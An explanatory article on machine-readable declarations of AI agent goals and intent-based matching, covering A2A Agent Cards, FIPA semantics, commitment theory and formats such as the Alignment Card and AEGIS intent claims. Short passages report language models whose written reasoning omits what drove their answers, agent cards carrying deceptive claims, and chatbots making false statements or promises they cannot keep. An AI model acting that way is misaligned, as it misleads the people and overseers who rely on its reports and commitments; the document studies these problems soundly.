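# Machine-readable declarations of agent goals and intent-based matching between autonomous agents

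## Agents, agent cards and declared intent

An intent declaration is a structured file or message that states what an AI agent is trying to achieve, which goals take priority when they conflict, and which harms it will not cause. Either the agent or its operator can publish it. Other software can read the declaration without human help, and a matching service can use it to pair agents with compatible goals. Most of the formats and services built on this idea date from 2025 and 2026 and are drafts or small projects. The Agent Card, the best-known format for describing agents, has no field for goals.

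An agent here is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Today it usually consists of a language model connected to a memory and to tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, distinguish agents from ordinary automated workflows, in which the programmer fixes the steps in advance, because an agent's language model chooses the steps as it goes. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, such as a shopper who sends an assistant to look for a laptop or a company whose agent answers customers.

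Wibowo and Polyzos also distinguish closed systems, where one operator controls several agents, from open ones, where agents from different developers interact. Declared intent matters mostly in open systems, because an agent that encounters an unfamiliar one has only the information the other side has published. In a closed system, an operator who set every agent's goals can look them up.

Agents that don't know each other usually find each other through a registry, a searchable store of agent descriptions. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six discovery mechanisms. They range from central catalogues, to which publishers submit entries after proving that they own a domain or a code account, to descriptions that each publisher hosts itself and clients fetch from there. A broker not only stores descriptions but also reads them and proposes or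 arranges pairings. Where the distinction matters, a matchmaker only introduces the two parties, while a broker in the narrow sense also relays their interactions.

Guo and colleagues reduce discovery to two questions, "What can I offer?" and "What do I need?". Their answer to the first is a profile of skills, tools and operating limits such as latency, and their answer to the second is a task. They use "intent" to mean that task, turned into a search query. Neither question covers what the other party wants from the interaction or would refuse to do during it.

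### Two agents and a laptop

Suppose a buyer's agent is looking for a used laptop. It will pay up to 600 dollars and will not reveal its owner's address before payment. A seller's agent is offering a laptop. It will accept 450 dollars or more, aims to sell within two days, and asks for an address before it quotes a delivery charge.

Any price from 450 to 600 dollars suits both sides, but their rules about the address conflict. The seller's agent will not quote delivery without the address, the buyer's agent will not release it until it has paid, and a careful buyer does not pay before seeing the total. Two agents that know only each other's skills may exchange many messages before either discovers the conflict, and the seller has only two days. If both had published their rules beforehand, a broker could have spotted the conflict before the first message.

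### What an Agent Card holds

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol, first released by Google, that lets agents built by different companies hand tasks to one another. Each agent has an Agent Card, a JSON file that describes it. The publisher normally puts the card at a fixed path on its own site, /.well-known/agent-card.json. A client fetches the card, reads the list of skills, picks an address and sends a task.

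The field reference for version 1.0, Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, lists fourteen fields for the card, eight of them required. For the laptop seller they might look like this:

| Required field | What it contains | Possible entry for the seller's agent |
|---|---|---|
| name | A human-readable name | Laptop Resale Agent |
| description | Free text on the agent's purpose | Sells used laptops and answers questions about them |
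| supportedInterfaces | Addresses in order of preference, each with a protocol version | One HTTPS address, version 1.0 |
| version | The version of the agent itself | 1.2.0 |
| capabilities | Optional protocol features | Streaming off, push notifications on |
| defaultInputModes | Media types the agent accepts | Plain text |
| defaultOutputModes | Media types the agent returns | Plain text, JSON |
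| skills | Abilities, each with an identifier, name, description and tags | Quote a price; arrange delivery |

The optional fields name the publisher, explain how a caller logs in, link to documentation and an icon, and carry digital signatures.

From all this, a buyer's agent can learn where to send a message and what sort of answer to expect, but not the 450-dollar floor, the two-day deadline or the demand for an address. The description comes closest to a statement of goals. The seller could write "must sell by Friday" there, but the description is free text, and no rule tells clients to look for a deadline in it or publishers how to phrase one. Skills are hardly better defined. The second part of Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), lists a defined meaning for skills among the things A2A still lacks. It describes skills as names, tags and examples, so developers need a language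 model or their own routing table to match a task to an agent.

The first part of the guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a task can end in a "rejected" state, or pause in another state while the agent waits for a credential or an approval. The buyer's agent therefore learns what the seller's agent will not do only after asking for it.

Some of these omissions are deliberate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has a principle of opaque execution, under which agents collaborate on the basis of declared capabilities and need not share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. A company can then offer an agent to competitors without exposing how it works. Publishing a goal need not break this principle, because the seller's agent can announce that it wants to sell within two days and keep its bargaining plan to itself. A card could carry such an announcement in an extension,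 which has an identifier and its own parameters and can be marked as one that clients must understand and comply with. The Alignment Card, a proposed format for an agent's values and limits, is one attempt to supply the missing content.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a correctly signed agent card can still contain deceptive claims about what the agent does, because the signature only ties the text to a publisher and protects it from tampering. A signed list of goals would have the same limitation.

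### Capability, permission, instruction and intent

Four things tend to run together in talk about agents, and a broker that mistakes one for another will make bad matches.

A capability is something the agent is able to do. The buyer's agent can search listings, compare specifications and submit a payment. (A2A's own vocabulary is a trap at this point: the field called "capabilities" covers protocol features such as streaming, and what most people would call capabilities sit under "skills".)

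A permission is an action that a person or system with the relevant authority allows. The buyer's agent might hold a payment token with a limit of 600 dollars. Its software could still submit a payment of 900 dollars, but the bank would decline it. In Google Cloud's version of A2A, a caller needs a particular OAuth scope, a named grant of access, before it can send an agent a message. The security fields on an Agent Card describe the permissions a caller needs. They do not list what the agent itself may do with its owner's money or data.

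An instruction is a message that directs the agent to do something. The principal might tell the agent, "Find me a used laptop for 600 dollars or less, and keep my address private until you have paid." Instructions can also come from people and programs with no authority over the agent. If the seller's agent writes "send me your address", the buyer's agent has no duty to follow that instruction.

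Intent is what the agent is trying to bring about, together with the limits it observes. For the buyer's agent, that means getting a working laptop at a good price while keeping the address private until payment. Intent covers more than any single instruction. If the seller's agent offers collection from a shop, the owner's message doesn't cover the offer, but accepting it fits the intent because collection gets the laptop without revealing the address.

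The request for the address shows how capability, permission, instruction and intention differ. The buyer's agent is able to send the address, and it may have permission if the owner stored the address in a profile for the agent's use. It has just received an instruction to send it, but it does not intend to, at least not yet. Price is a simpler example. Permission to spend 600 dollars is not evidence that the agent intends to spend that much, and a broker that confused the two would give the seller the whole bargaining margin.

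### From KQML to the drafts of 2026

Researchers worked on agent descriptions three decades before A2A. In the early 1990s a programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), a set of message types for programs that share knowledge. One type let an agent advertise the requests it would handle, and others let an agent ask an intermediary to recommend a suitable agent or pass on a request. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, later specified a message language that defines messages in terms of what the sender believes and wants. It also specified a directory where agents could register their services.

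In the 2000s the effort moved to semantic web services, which were online services with descriptions in formal logic. OWL-S, which its designers submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium in 2004, described a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects, so that a program could select one without human help. The Web Service Modeling Ontology, submitted the following year, came closer to declared intent by formally describing the requester's goal separately from the services that might satisfy it. Neither caught on widely. Someone had to write every description in logic, using a vocabulary that the other side shared. An Agent Card is far easier to write because much of it is ordinary prose for a language model to read, but this also causes the vagueness described above.

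Google launched A2A in April 2025 and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, was frozen on 12 March 2026. In the latest change of governance, on 17 August 2026, A2A became a project of the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) dates its formation to 9 December 2025 and names Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as founding contributors. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes the change as a move from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio into its specialised body for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, is also a project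 of the Agentic AI Foundation.

Meanwhile, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's core protocols, received many proposals. Some would locate agents through the domain name system, which translates site names into network addresses. Others define new description files. *AgentCard* (2026), an Internet-Draft from April, has the same name as A2A's file but defines a different format. It includes a unique identity, capability identifiers and a minimum energy price derived from Landauer's principle, which sets a physical lower limit on the energy needed to erase one bit.

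An individual draft of this kind has no standing as a standard. Anyone can submit one under their own name without the IETF's endorsement, so a company that announces its format is "at the IETF" may mean only that an employee uploaded a document. The draft expires after six months unless its author posts a new version. Adoption by a working group gives it somewhat more standing, but to become a standard it must still pass review across the IETF and be approved by the steering group. Most individual drafts never get that far. The file name usually shows a draft's status. A working group's draft begins with "draft-ietf", while an individual one begins with "draft", usually followed by the author's surname.

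### How many agents publish a card

Figures for A2A's adoption differ widely because they count different things. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026, but an organisation can support it without publishing an Agent Card. *The A2A Standard* (August 2026), by API Evangelist, a consultancy that catalogues programming interfaces, reports that 65 organisations publish a card and that a conformant client can read ten of those cards.

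For *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026), Lane, who runs API Evangelist, requested an agent card from each of the 22,341 unique host names in the firm's catalogue, at both the current path and an older one that A2A dropped in July 2025. Of these hosts, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers served a card. Lane reports this as 0.29 percent of the reachable hosts, but that is the share of all hosts on the list; the share of those that answered is 0.32 percent. Fifteen of the 65 cards were only at the old path, where a current client would not look.

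The count of 65 cards within one catalogue looks sound, but the count of ten that passed is much less reliable. Lane reports grading the cards against version 1.0, yet lists as an error that some of them use the field supportedInterfaces in place of additionalInterfaces, even though version 1.0 requires supportedInterfaces. Quarkus, an open-source Java project, explains in its release notes for an A2A toolkit that the new field replaced three older ones: url, preferredTransport and additionalInterfaces. Lane also marks cards down for lacking a top-level url or protocolVersion, but version 1.0 moved both inside the list of interfaces. One of the ten cards that passed, from the software company Pydantic, declares a preferredTransport, which belongs to the older format.

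The grading therefore seems to follow version 0.3. Some of the 41 cards that Lane failed outright may be valid under 1.0, and some of the ten may be readable only by clients that still accept the older form, as the official toolkits can. Other faults would count under either version, such as the twelve cards whose skills are not a list. API Evangelist also discloses that it generated the August report with AI, another reason to treat the ten as provisional.

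Guirao Aguilera and colleagues ran a much larger survey, probing 36.1 million registered domains from a March 2026 index of the web. They kept only files that contained all eight fields required by version 1.0 and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. They may have missed cards on subdomains, because their list held only registered domains, while Lane's also included the addresses of developer portals and documentation pages.

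A public card is also an imperfect sign that an agent uses A2A. Lane found that two of the ten passing cards, Pydantic's and a live-music archive's, point to MCP servers, and concludes that publishers want a standard way to describe what they offer more than they want the protocol. Agents can also use A2A without publishing a card on the open web. The Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes A2A, reports that Huawei uses the protocol between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants, but it gives no traffic figures for either.

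## What kind of statement a declared intent is

Suppose the seller's agent from the laptop example adds this line to its card on Monday: "This agent intends to sell the laptop by Friday." A buyer's agent could take the line as a report about the seller's software, a forecast of what that software will do, or a promise.

A report describes the agent at the moment of publication, so it is false if the agent did not have the stated intention then, and later events cannot make it false. A forecast concerns behaviour, so it is wrong if the agent does not act as predicted, whatever its internal state. A forecast with a probability is harder to refute. If an operator gives a 90 percent chance of a sale, one unsold laptop does not prove the operator wrong, but a long run of such cases in which far fewer than 90 percent sell would. A promise creates an obligation to another party. It is broken, rather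 than false, if the deadline passes without the promised act and the other party has not released the agent.

The three readings can give different verdicts on the same week:

| What happens | Report | Forecast of a sale | Promise to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner changes her mind on Wednesday and the agent withdraws the laptop | True | False | Broken |
| The agent never meant to sell, but accepts a surprise offer on Thursday | False | True | Kept |
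| The agent tries all week and no buyer appears | True | False | Broken |

### Intention as an inner state

Reading a declared intent as a report of what an agent intends requires an account of what it is for software to intend something. The usual account goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone may want to go to the cinema and also want to stay at home. Once she intends to go, she works out how to get there, rules out plans that conflict with going, and no longer keeps reconsidering whether to go.

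Computer scientists turned this into the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true about the world, its desires are the outcomes it would prefer, and its intentions are the desires it has chosen to pursue. A typical BDI program repeatedly updates its beliefs from new input, considers which desires it could pursue, commits to some of them, picks a plan and carries out a step. With a day left, the seller's agent might believe that the best offer so far is 470 dollars, desire both a high price and a quick sale, and intend to accept the offer.

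Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990), tried to define how stubborn an intention has to be. They start from what they call a persistent goal. An agent has *p* as a persistent goal when three conditions hold:

- it believes that *p* is not true now;
- it wants *p* to be true later;
- it will not give up wanting *p* until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

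An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done it, knowing at the time that it was about to do it, so accidental success doesn't count. An agent that met only these conditions would be fanatical, because it would keep trying to sell the laptop after its owner had decided to keep it. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a kind of intention that depends on a reason and lapses when the agent stops believing the reason holds. Nearly all intentions of an agent that works for somebody else depend on a reason in this way, so a declaration that omits the reason makes the intention look firmer than it is.

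A programming language can build such states into an agent. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues) criticizes earlier agent languages for storing "goals" as sequences of actions, while the theories treated a goal as a description of a state to reach. Its language, GOAL, gives each agent a belief base and a goal base, both written in the same logic. A goal must be consistent, and the agent must not believe that it has already achieved it. By default, the agent drops a goal only when it believes it has succeeded, but a programmer can add an instruction to drop one. This default makes the agent more persistent than Cohen and Levesque require.

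*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* uses the example of a shopping agent with the goal that two books are bought. Separate rules link the agent's beliefs and goals to actions. For example, one rule allows the agent to search for a book if it believes it is on the bookshop's main page and has the goal of buying that book. The goal itself contains nothing about web pages or shopping carts. The report reading is clear for an agent like this, because "this agent intends G" is true when G is in the goal base, and an operator could copy the goal base into a declaration.

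In GOAL, having two separate goals does not imply a goal of achieving both at once. An agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema, since it might achieve them at different times. So if a seller lists "the laptop is sold" and "the owner has received 450 dollars" as separate goals, it has not said that it would refuse 400 dollars for the laptop.

### FIPA's messages

FIPA, the standards body mentioned earlier, applied the same theory to communication. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) gives each type of message a precondition, which must hold before an agent can send it, and a rational effect, which is the result the sender is after. When agent *i* uses "inform" to tell agent *j* that φ, the two are:

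Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Rational effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that *j* believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* is unsure but thinks one is more likely. So the sender *i* must believe φ and must not think that the receiver *j* already has a view on it. It sends the message so that the receiver will believe φ too.

FIPA defines both "agree" and "cancel" as reports of the sender's intentions, and neither definition creates an obligation. "Agree" is a special case of "inform", in which *i* informs *j* that *i* intends to perform an action once some condition holds. If a seller's agent agrees to ship on Thursday, it has formally reported an intention rather than made a promise. "Cancel" tells the receiver that the sender no longer intends the receiver to do something.

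These reports are always true in FIPA's model because of two assumptions. The first is that senders are sincere, which rules out lies. A footnote puts agents that might prefer to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, outside the specification's scope. The second is that agents are never mistaken about their own minds, because in the underlying logic an agent has an intention exactly when it believes it does. The first assumption fits poorly with software from competing companies, and the second with language models, which produce sentences about themselves the same way they produce any others.

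### The verification objection

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, attacked this approach in 1998, while FIPA was still drafting its standard. Michael Wooldridge pressed the same problem in the following two years. Their objection can be set out in five steps:

1. Agents from different builders can understand one another only if they comply with a common standard.
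2. A standard is useless without a test of compliance. When a deal collapses, somebody has to be able to find out which agent broke the rules.
3. Under FIPA's definitions, whether a message complies depends on what the sender believed and intended.
4. An outsider can observe an agent's messages and actions, but not its beliefs and intentions.
5. So no outsider can establish whether an agent complies, and the definitions cannot serve as a standard.

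The second step supplies the criterion that an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms, which Wooldridge (2000) calls verifiability in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. One reason to accept it is that companies keep their code secret. Singh also argued that reading the code would not show whether an agent believes what it says. If one agent tells another that it is raining, an inspector could look for the word "raining" in a data structure called "beliefs". But most agents have no such structure, and two agents with identical ones may behave differently because the rest of their code differs. Without a rule for identifying beliefs in the code, anyone can claim anything about what the agent believes. Compliance then depends on the designer's word, and a programmer could achieve it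 by inserting a comment that the program is correct.

That second argument goes too far if it is meant to cover every agent. The GOAL language defines what counts as a goal and how goals affect action. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) similarly presents a language whose definitions are intended to make verification realistic. But these solutions work only for builders who accept a particular formalism, and nobody can impose one on every builder in an open system.

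Some of the worry proved justified in practice. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* explains that JADE, a platform for building agents that use FIPA's language, did not explicitly take the meanings of messages into account. The add-on checks, for instance, that the content of an "inform" message is a proposition and not an action, which catches malformed messages but does not detect lies.

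### Reading a language model's reasoning

Today's agents provide evidence that Singh's critics and allies did not have. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. The seller's agent, for example, might write "the owner wants this gone by Friday, so 460 will do". Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also train a probe, a small classifier, to detect patterns associated with a particular belief or plan.

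Neither written reasoning nor a probe gives direct access to a goal base. Written reasoning is more output from the same model, and it can leave out what drove the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. For a probe, somebody must first label examples of a model intending or not intending something, which requires answering the question that Singh thought had no unique answer.

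An agent also includes more than its model. The text closest to a goal base is often the operator's standing prompt, which an auditor can read. But the prompt is an instruction, and the model may not follow it.

The objection is therefore weaker for an operator or auditor who has the prompts, logs and model weights. They can gather evidence about what the agent is pursuing and draw conclusions with varying confidence, which is much better than taking the designer's word. The buyer's agent has none of this material, and the seller couldn't safely share it, because the reasoning that would prove the Friday deadline sincere would probably also reveal the 450-dollar floor.

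### Social commitments

Singh's own solution was to define a message by how it changes what agents publicly owe one another, not by the sender's state of mind. A winning bid at Sotheby's obliges the bidder to pay the price even if he never intended to, and an agent's offer can bind the agent in the same way. Researchers call this obligation a social commitment. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) writes it as a tuple ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, in which debtor *x* owes creditor *y* the action α once condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases it.

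Suppose the seller's agent writes, "If you pay 500 dollars by noon on Wednesday, I will ship the laptop by Thursday evening." The commitment can then go through these stages:

- **Created.** The message makes the seller the debtor and the buyer the creditor, on condition of payment. If noon on Wednesday passes without a payment, the commitment lapses. If the buyer pays in time, the seller owes the shipment unconditionally.
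- **Discharged.** The seller ships the laptop by Thursday evening.
- **Cancelled.** The seller withdraws. Singh lets agents cancel, but only under further commitments that govern cancellation, such as a duty to refund. Otherwise a seller could escape any obligation by cancelling a minute before the deadline. (The buyer can also release the seller.)
- **Violated.** Thursday evening passes with no shipment, no valid cancellation and no release.

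An observer with the messages, the payment record and the courier's receipt can tell which stage the commitment has reached without inspecting either agent's internal state. Singh also offers a substitute for sincerity that can be checked publicly. His sample marketplace rules require a seller to quote every buyer the same price within a given period, which a checker can verify by comparing messages, without knowing the seller's beliefs.

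Some lines of an intent declaration work better as commitments than others. "This agent will not pass on your address" is clearly owed to the person whose address it is, and passing the address on would clearly break it. An agent that declares "This agent aims to sell by Friday" breaks no commitment if the laptop stays unsold, because no particular buyer is wronged, and a sensible seller would not want to owe anyone a sale. Goals are therefore more naturally read as reports or forecasts, and harm policies as promises, even when they are in the same file.

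An agent can also break a public promise without the other party knowing. If the seller passes the buyer's address to an advertiser, the buyer may never find out. Singh's approach removes the need to inspect the agent's internal state, but someone still has to observe what the agent does to detect a breach.

### Who is speaking

Which reading makes sense also depends on who makes the statement. If an operator writes the file by hand, "this agent intends to sell by Friday" is a company's statement about its software. The company can offer a forecast because it knows what it told the agent to do and may have tested it. It can also make a promise, since it has a legal identity and money to pay damages. A report is harder because the company knows best how it designed the agent, and a file that was accurate in March may be wrong if the model changes in April.

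A statement that the model generates is closer to a report by the agent itself. It may also vary between runs, or change because a counterparty's message influenced the model. Such a statement does not necessarily bind the operator. Tang and colleagues recall a standard result in the theory of commitments, that one agent cannot directly commit another. If a chatbot says that a colleague will call back, the colleague is not obliged to call unless the chatbot had some way to delegate the task. By the same logic, a model's promise binds the operator only if the operator has authorised the model to make promises, or if some outside rule makes the operator answerable.

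Courts can supply that rule. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline was therefore liable for a false statement rather than a broken promise. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

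A third party, such as a testing firm, can also run the agent through several hundred simulated sales and publish a forecast, or examine the model and report what it finds. It cannot promise anything on the agent's behalf, and is accountable to its readers at most for having carried out the tests it describes. Even a signed file does not show whether its publisher is reporting, forecasting or promising.

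### A sincere goal without the means

Suppose the marketplace has suspended the seller's account. The agent still runs and sincerely declares its goal of selling by Friday, but none of its tools can accept an offer.

As a report of the agent's goal, the declaration is true. GOAL requires that a goal be consistent and that the agent not believe it has already been achieved, but it doesn't require the agent to have the means to achieve it. On Cohen and Levesque's account, the declaration is also true as long as the agent does not know that a sale is impossible. Once the agent learns this, it drops the goal, and a declaration left unchanged on the server becomes false.

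If the declaration is a forecast, its accuracy depends on what it predicts. The agent may well try to sell the laptop, drafting replies and calling a tool that returns an error each time, and a forecast that it will try would then be correct. A forecast that the laptop will be sold is almost certainly wrong, unless the owner sells it to a neighbour.

If the agent has promised a buyer the laptop, Tang and colleagues would call this an empty commitment, which is a promise of later action that the agent's tools and runtime cannot carry out. Their example is a chatbot that offers to remind a user of something tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. They draw on the philosopher John Searle's point that a promise presupposes the speaker's ability to perform the act. They distinguish failures of capability, where no tool does the job, from failures of timing, where the agent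 will not be running at the right moment, and failures of agency, where someone else must act and the agent cannot delegate. The suspended seller has a capability failure. Anyone who knows the agent's configuration can detect it on Monday, whereas a broken promise can be detected only when the deadline passes.

On Singh's account the buyer has still received a promise, so the commitment exists and the seller will violate it on Friday. Both verdicts are useful, because the buyer needs a claim on Friday and a broker needs a warning on Monday, before it sends anyone to this seller. But the agent's sincerity is of very little use to the broker on its own, because the broker needs to know what the agent can do as well as what it wants.

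### Classifying intents by shared outcome

A broker also needs to recognise when two declarations concern the same event. In a sale, the buyer's agent declares an intent to buy and the seller's agent an intent to sell, and a vocabulary built around one party's action puts these under different headings. Schema.org, a widely used vocabulary for labelling web pages, has separate entries for buying and selling. FIPA's message types don't identify the event, since a "request" could be for anything from changing a calendar entry to launching a missile.

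Hardman's proposed taxonomy, Syntelos, classifies an interaction by its *telos*, the potential outcome that all rational participants could accept as its point. It has eight top-level categories: relate, share, care, serve, align, trade, operate and govern. Both laptop agents would declare /trade/deal, the category for exchanges on negotiable terms, and each would add its role. The broker would then check that the categories are identical and the roles fit together. Because the categories form a tree, an owner can block everything under /trade but allow an exception, such as auctions of vintage cameras.

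Choosing the right level takes judgement because an act can have both near and distant purposes. Someone who clicks "Watch" to see a film may want to see it to improve her samba. Hardman chooses the most distant purpose that the parties can still agree on. Two people on a dating site can therefore share a category even if they expect very different outcomes.

This helps strangers find each other by leaving out the goals they do not share. The laptop agents match perfectly under /trade/deal, but the seller's deadline and the dispute over the address have to go into the parameters and terms attached to the label. The label also depends on the sender's honesty. In one of Hardman's examples, a phone agent accepts a bank's call because the bank identifies itself as an existing creditor, and blocks a scammer who calls as a lender selling a new loan, but a scammer who used the word "creditor" would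 get through.

Hardman describes the categories as provisional and leaves a standards organisation to formalise them. He also separates consent to a category from consent to terms, so agreeing to an identity check means agreeing to start the process, not to hand over a passport number. A Syntelos label is therefore closer to an invitation than a promise, and a seller who posts one can turn down every offer without breaking a commitment.

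## How goals, priorities and harm policies are written down

A category such as /trade/deal shows a broker what kind of event an agent wants to take part in, but not which of the agent's goals takes priority when two conflict, or what the agent refuses to do. Since late 2025, several projects have published formats for that information. The formats differ mostly in when someone writes the declaration and who reads it.

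### The Alignment Card

The Alignment Card, part of Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, is a JSON file that an operator publishes for other agents to read before dealing with the operator's agent. An A2A Agent Card can link to it through an `alignment` block. The example card in the project's repository seems to belong to a shopping assistant, so it is easy to compare with the laptop buyer.

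| Field | Entry in the example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| `aap_version` | 0.1.0 | Version of the format |
| `agent_id` | did:web:my-agent.example.com | An identifier tied to a web domain |
| `principal` | Type: human; relationship: delegated authority | Whom the agent acts for, and on what footing |
| `values.declared` | principal_benefit, transparency, minimal_data | What the agent claims to care about |
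| `values.conflicts_with` | deceptive_marketing, hidden_fees | Practices the agent objects to |
| `bounded_actions` | search, compare, recommend | What the agent may do on its own |
| `escalation_triggers` | If purchase_value > 100, escalate | When the agent must refer a decision to someone else |
| `forbidden_actions` | share_credentials, subscribe_to_services | What the agent must not do |
| `audit_commitment` | Format ap-trace-v1, 90 days, queryable | Which records the operator keeps, and for how long |

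The `principal` block shows a seller that a person has delegated some authority, but it doesn't name anyone, so the seller doesn't know whom to pursue if the deal goes wrong.

The declared values are identifiers, and none of them is a goal. An agent that books flights or sorts email could publish the same three values. To learn what this agent is trying to achieve, a broker would have to read the free-text description on the Agent Card. The `conflicts_with` list presumably feeds the project's compatibility check between two cards.

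Software matches the bounded and forbidden actions by name. The entry "exec: execute shell commands" covers any action called exec, and the words after the colon are only a description. An operator who wrote "exec: read files only" would therefore allow every shell command, including those that delete files. When an agent reports a compound action such as "exec, read", both parts must be on the bounded list.

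The escalation trigger doesn't specify a currency, and it seems inconsistent with the bounded actions. Its stated reason is that the purchase exceeds the autonomous spending limit, which suggests that the agent may spend up to 100 on its own. But the list of bounded actions doesn't include buying anything. Even in a file of fewer than thirty lines, a reader can't tell whether a purchase of 80 is allowed.

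Both forbidden actions and the objection to hidden fees protect the principal. The card contains almost nothing about what the agent will refrain from doing to a seller. The audit commitment is of some use to outsiders because it promises records that can be queried, but the example doesn't specify who can query them.

The format is young. PyPI (2026), the main index of Python packages, lists twelve releases of the AAP software between 1 and 27 February 2026, ending with 0.5.0. By May the JavaScript package had reached 0.6.2. Mnemom's README for it contains an example card marked 0.5.0, but a status line below it gives the current version as 0.1.1. Apart from the version number, the example card is the same as the one above. A sister project from Mnemom, the Agent Integrity Protocol, uses the same card to judge a model's reasoning before the agent acts.

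Other projects publish similar standing files. Agent Manifest, an open specification, describes an agent's identity, purpose, capabilities and boundaries in a file at a known web location, with a warning that the file does not guarantee the agent's behaviour.

### Declarations made at other moments

The operator writes a standing card before knowing what situations the agent will face, so the card can't explain a particular action. Like a standing card, two of the four formats below describe an agent in general. The other two describe one action at a time.

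*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file of constraints that is kept with a deployed agent. *IDL* (Feng, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July, defines an Intent Description Language for what an agent can contribute to a joint task and within what limits. In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), the agent submits a new declaration before every action. In AEGIS's *AIAM-1* (2026), a draft from April, the agent attaches an "intent claim" to each action it proposes.

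| Declaration | When it applies | Main fields | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Card | Throughout deployment | Allow and deny rules, obligations, escalation rules, evidence to keep, links to assurance frameworks | The agent itself, enforcement software, auditors |
| IDL description | Before and during collaboration | Identity, capabilities, autonomy envelope, supported intents, context, governance interface | Other agents and supervisory systems |
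| Intent Declaration Primitive | Before each action | Requested action, goal, reasoning basis, confidence, need for human judgment, mandate and session | An enforcement component, later a human reviewer |
| AEGIS intent claim | With each proposed action | Goal reference, reasoning summary, expected outcome, earlier actions it depends on, confidence | An authorisation gateway, later an investigator |

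A Policy Card is written for the agent itself, whereas an Alignment Card is written for parties that don't know the agent. According to the *Policy Cards* website, two agents with different cards will behave differently, but this is true only if each agent obeys its card or other software enforces it. A Policy Card also links to assurance frameworks, such as the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, so an auditor can trace a rule to the requirement behind it.

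IDL's autonomy envelope is more detailed than the Alignment Card's. It begins with one of four levels: an advisory agent only recommends, a supervised agent acts after approval, a bounded agent acts within declared limits, and an autonomous agent uses its full range of abilities subject to its escalation policy. Each limit has a dimension, an operator and a value. The buyer's 600-dollar ceiling would have the dimension `transaction-value`, the operator `max`, and a value with an amount and a standard currency code, which the Alignment Card's "100" lacks. Other dimensions cover the accounts the agent may touch, the data it may use, the types of operation it may perform and the impact it may have.

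Feng adds that the envelope grants no authority. The agent may do only what the declared envelope, the permissions tied to its login and any outside policy all allow, and the strictest limit applies.

The draft also divides the life of an intent into discovery, understanding, negotiation, commitment, execution and verification. An agent declares which phases it takes part in and can mark its commitments as binding, so readers can tell when it is making a promise. An agent that negotiates also lists which parameters are open, how many rounds it will accept and what happens if the rounds run out. The draft's JSON is only illustrative, so two developers could both follow it and publish incompatible files.

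The Intent Declaration Primitive has eleven required fields. Five hold identifiers or a time, one gives the step number, and the other five describe the action: what the agent requests, which goal it serves (up to 500 characters), the basis for the decision, the agent's confidence from 0 to 1, and whether a human should review it. The basis has a type, such as a fixed rule, an inference or an instruction, and a description of up to 1,000 characters.

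The enforcement component logs this declaration before the action runs and can use it to decide whether to allow the action. A rule that includes the declared purpose can allow one of two otherwise identical requests and refuse the other, which ordinary access rules cannot do. If the component refuses, it returns the reason and any available alternatives. An agent that tries again must explain what failed, what has changed and why it now expects to succeed.

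An AEGIS intent claim refers to a goal already registered with the agent's identity, together with a scope and constraints. The gateway denies any action whose reference matches no active goal. In AEGIS's worked example, a security agent detects that one computer has made 2,847 domain-name queries in five minutes, against a usual 120. The agent requests a search of the network logs, and its expected outcome is to retrieve records without changing any data. The gateway allows the search because the registered goal covers such searches and is limited to reading. It would have refused if the expected outcome had been deleting the computer's stored domain-name records.

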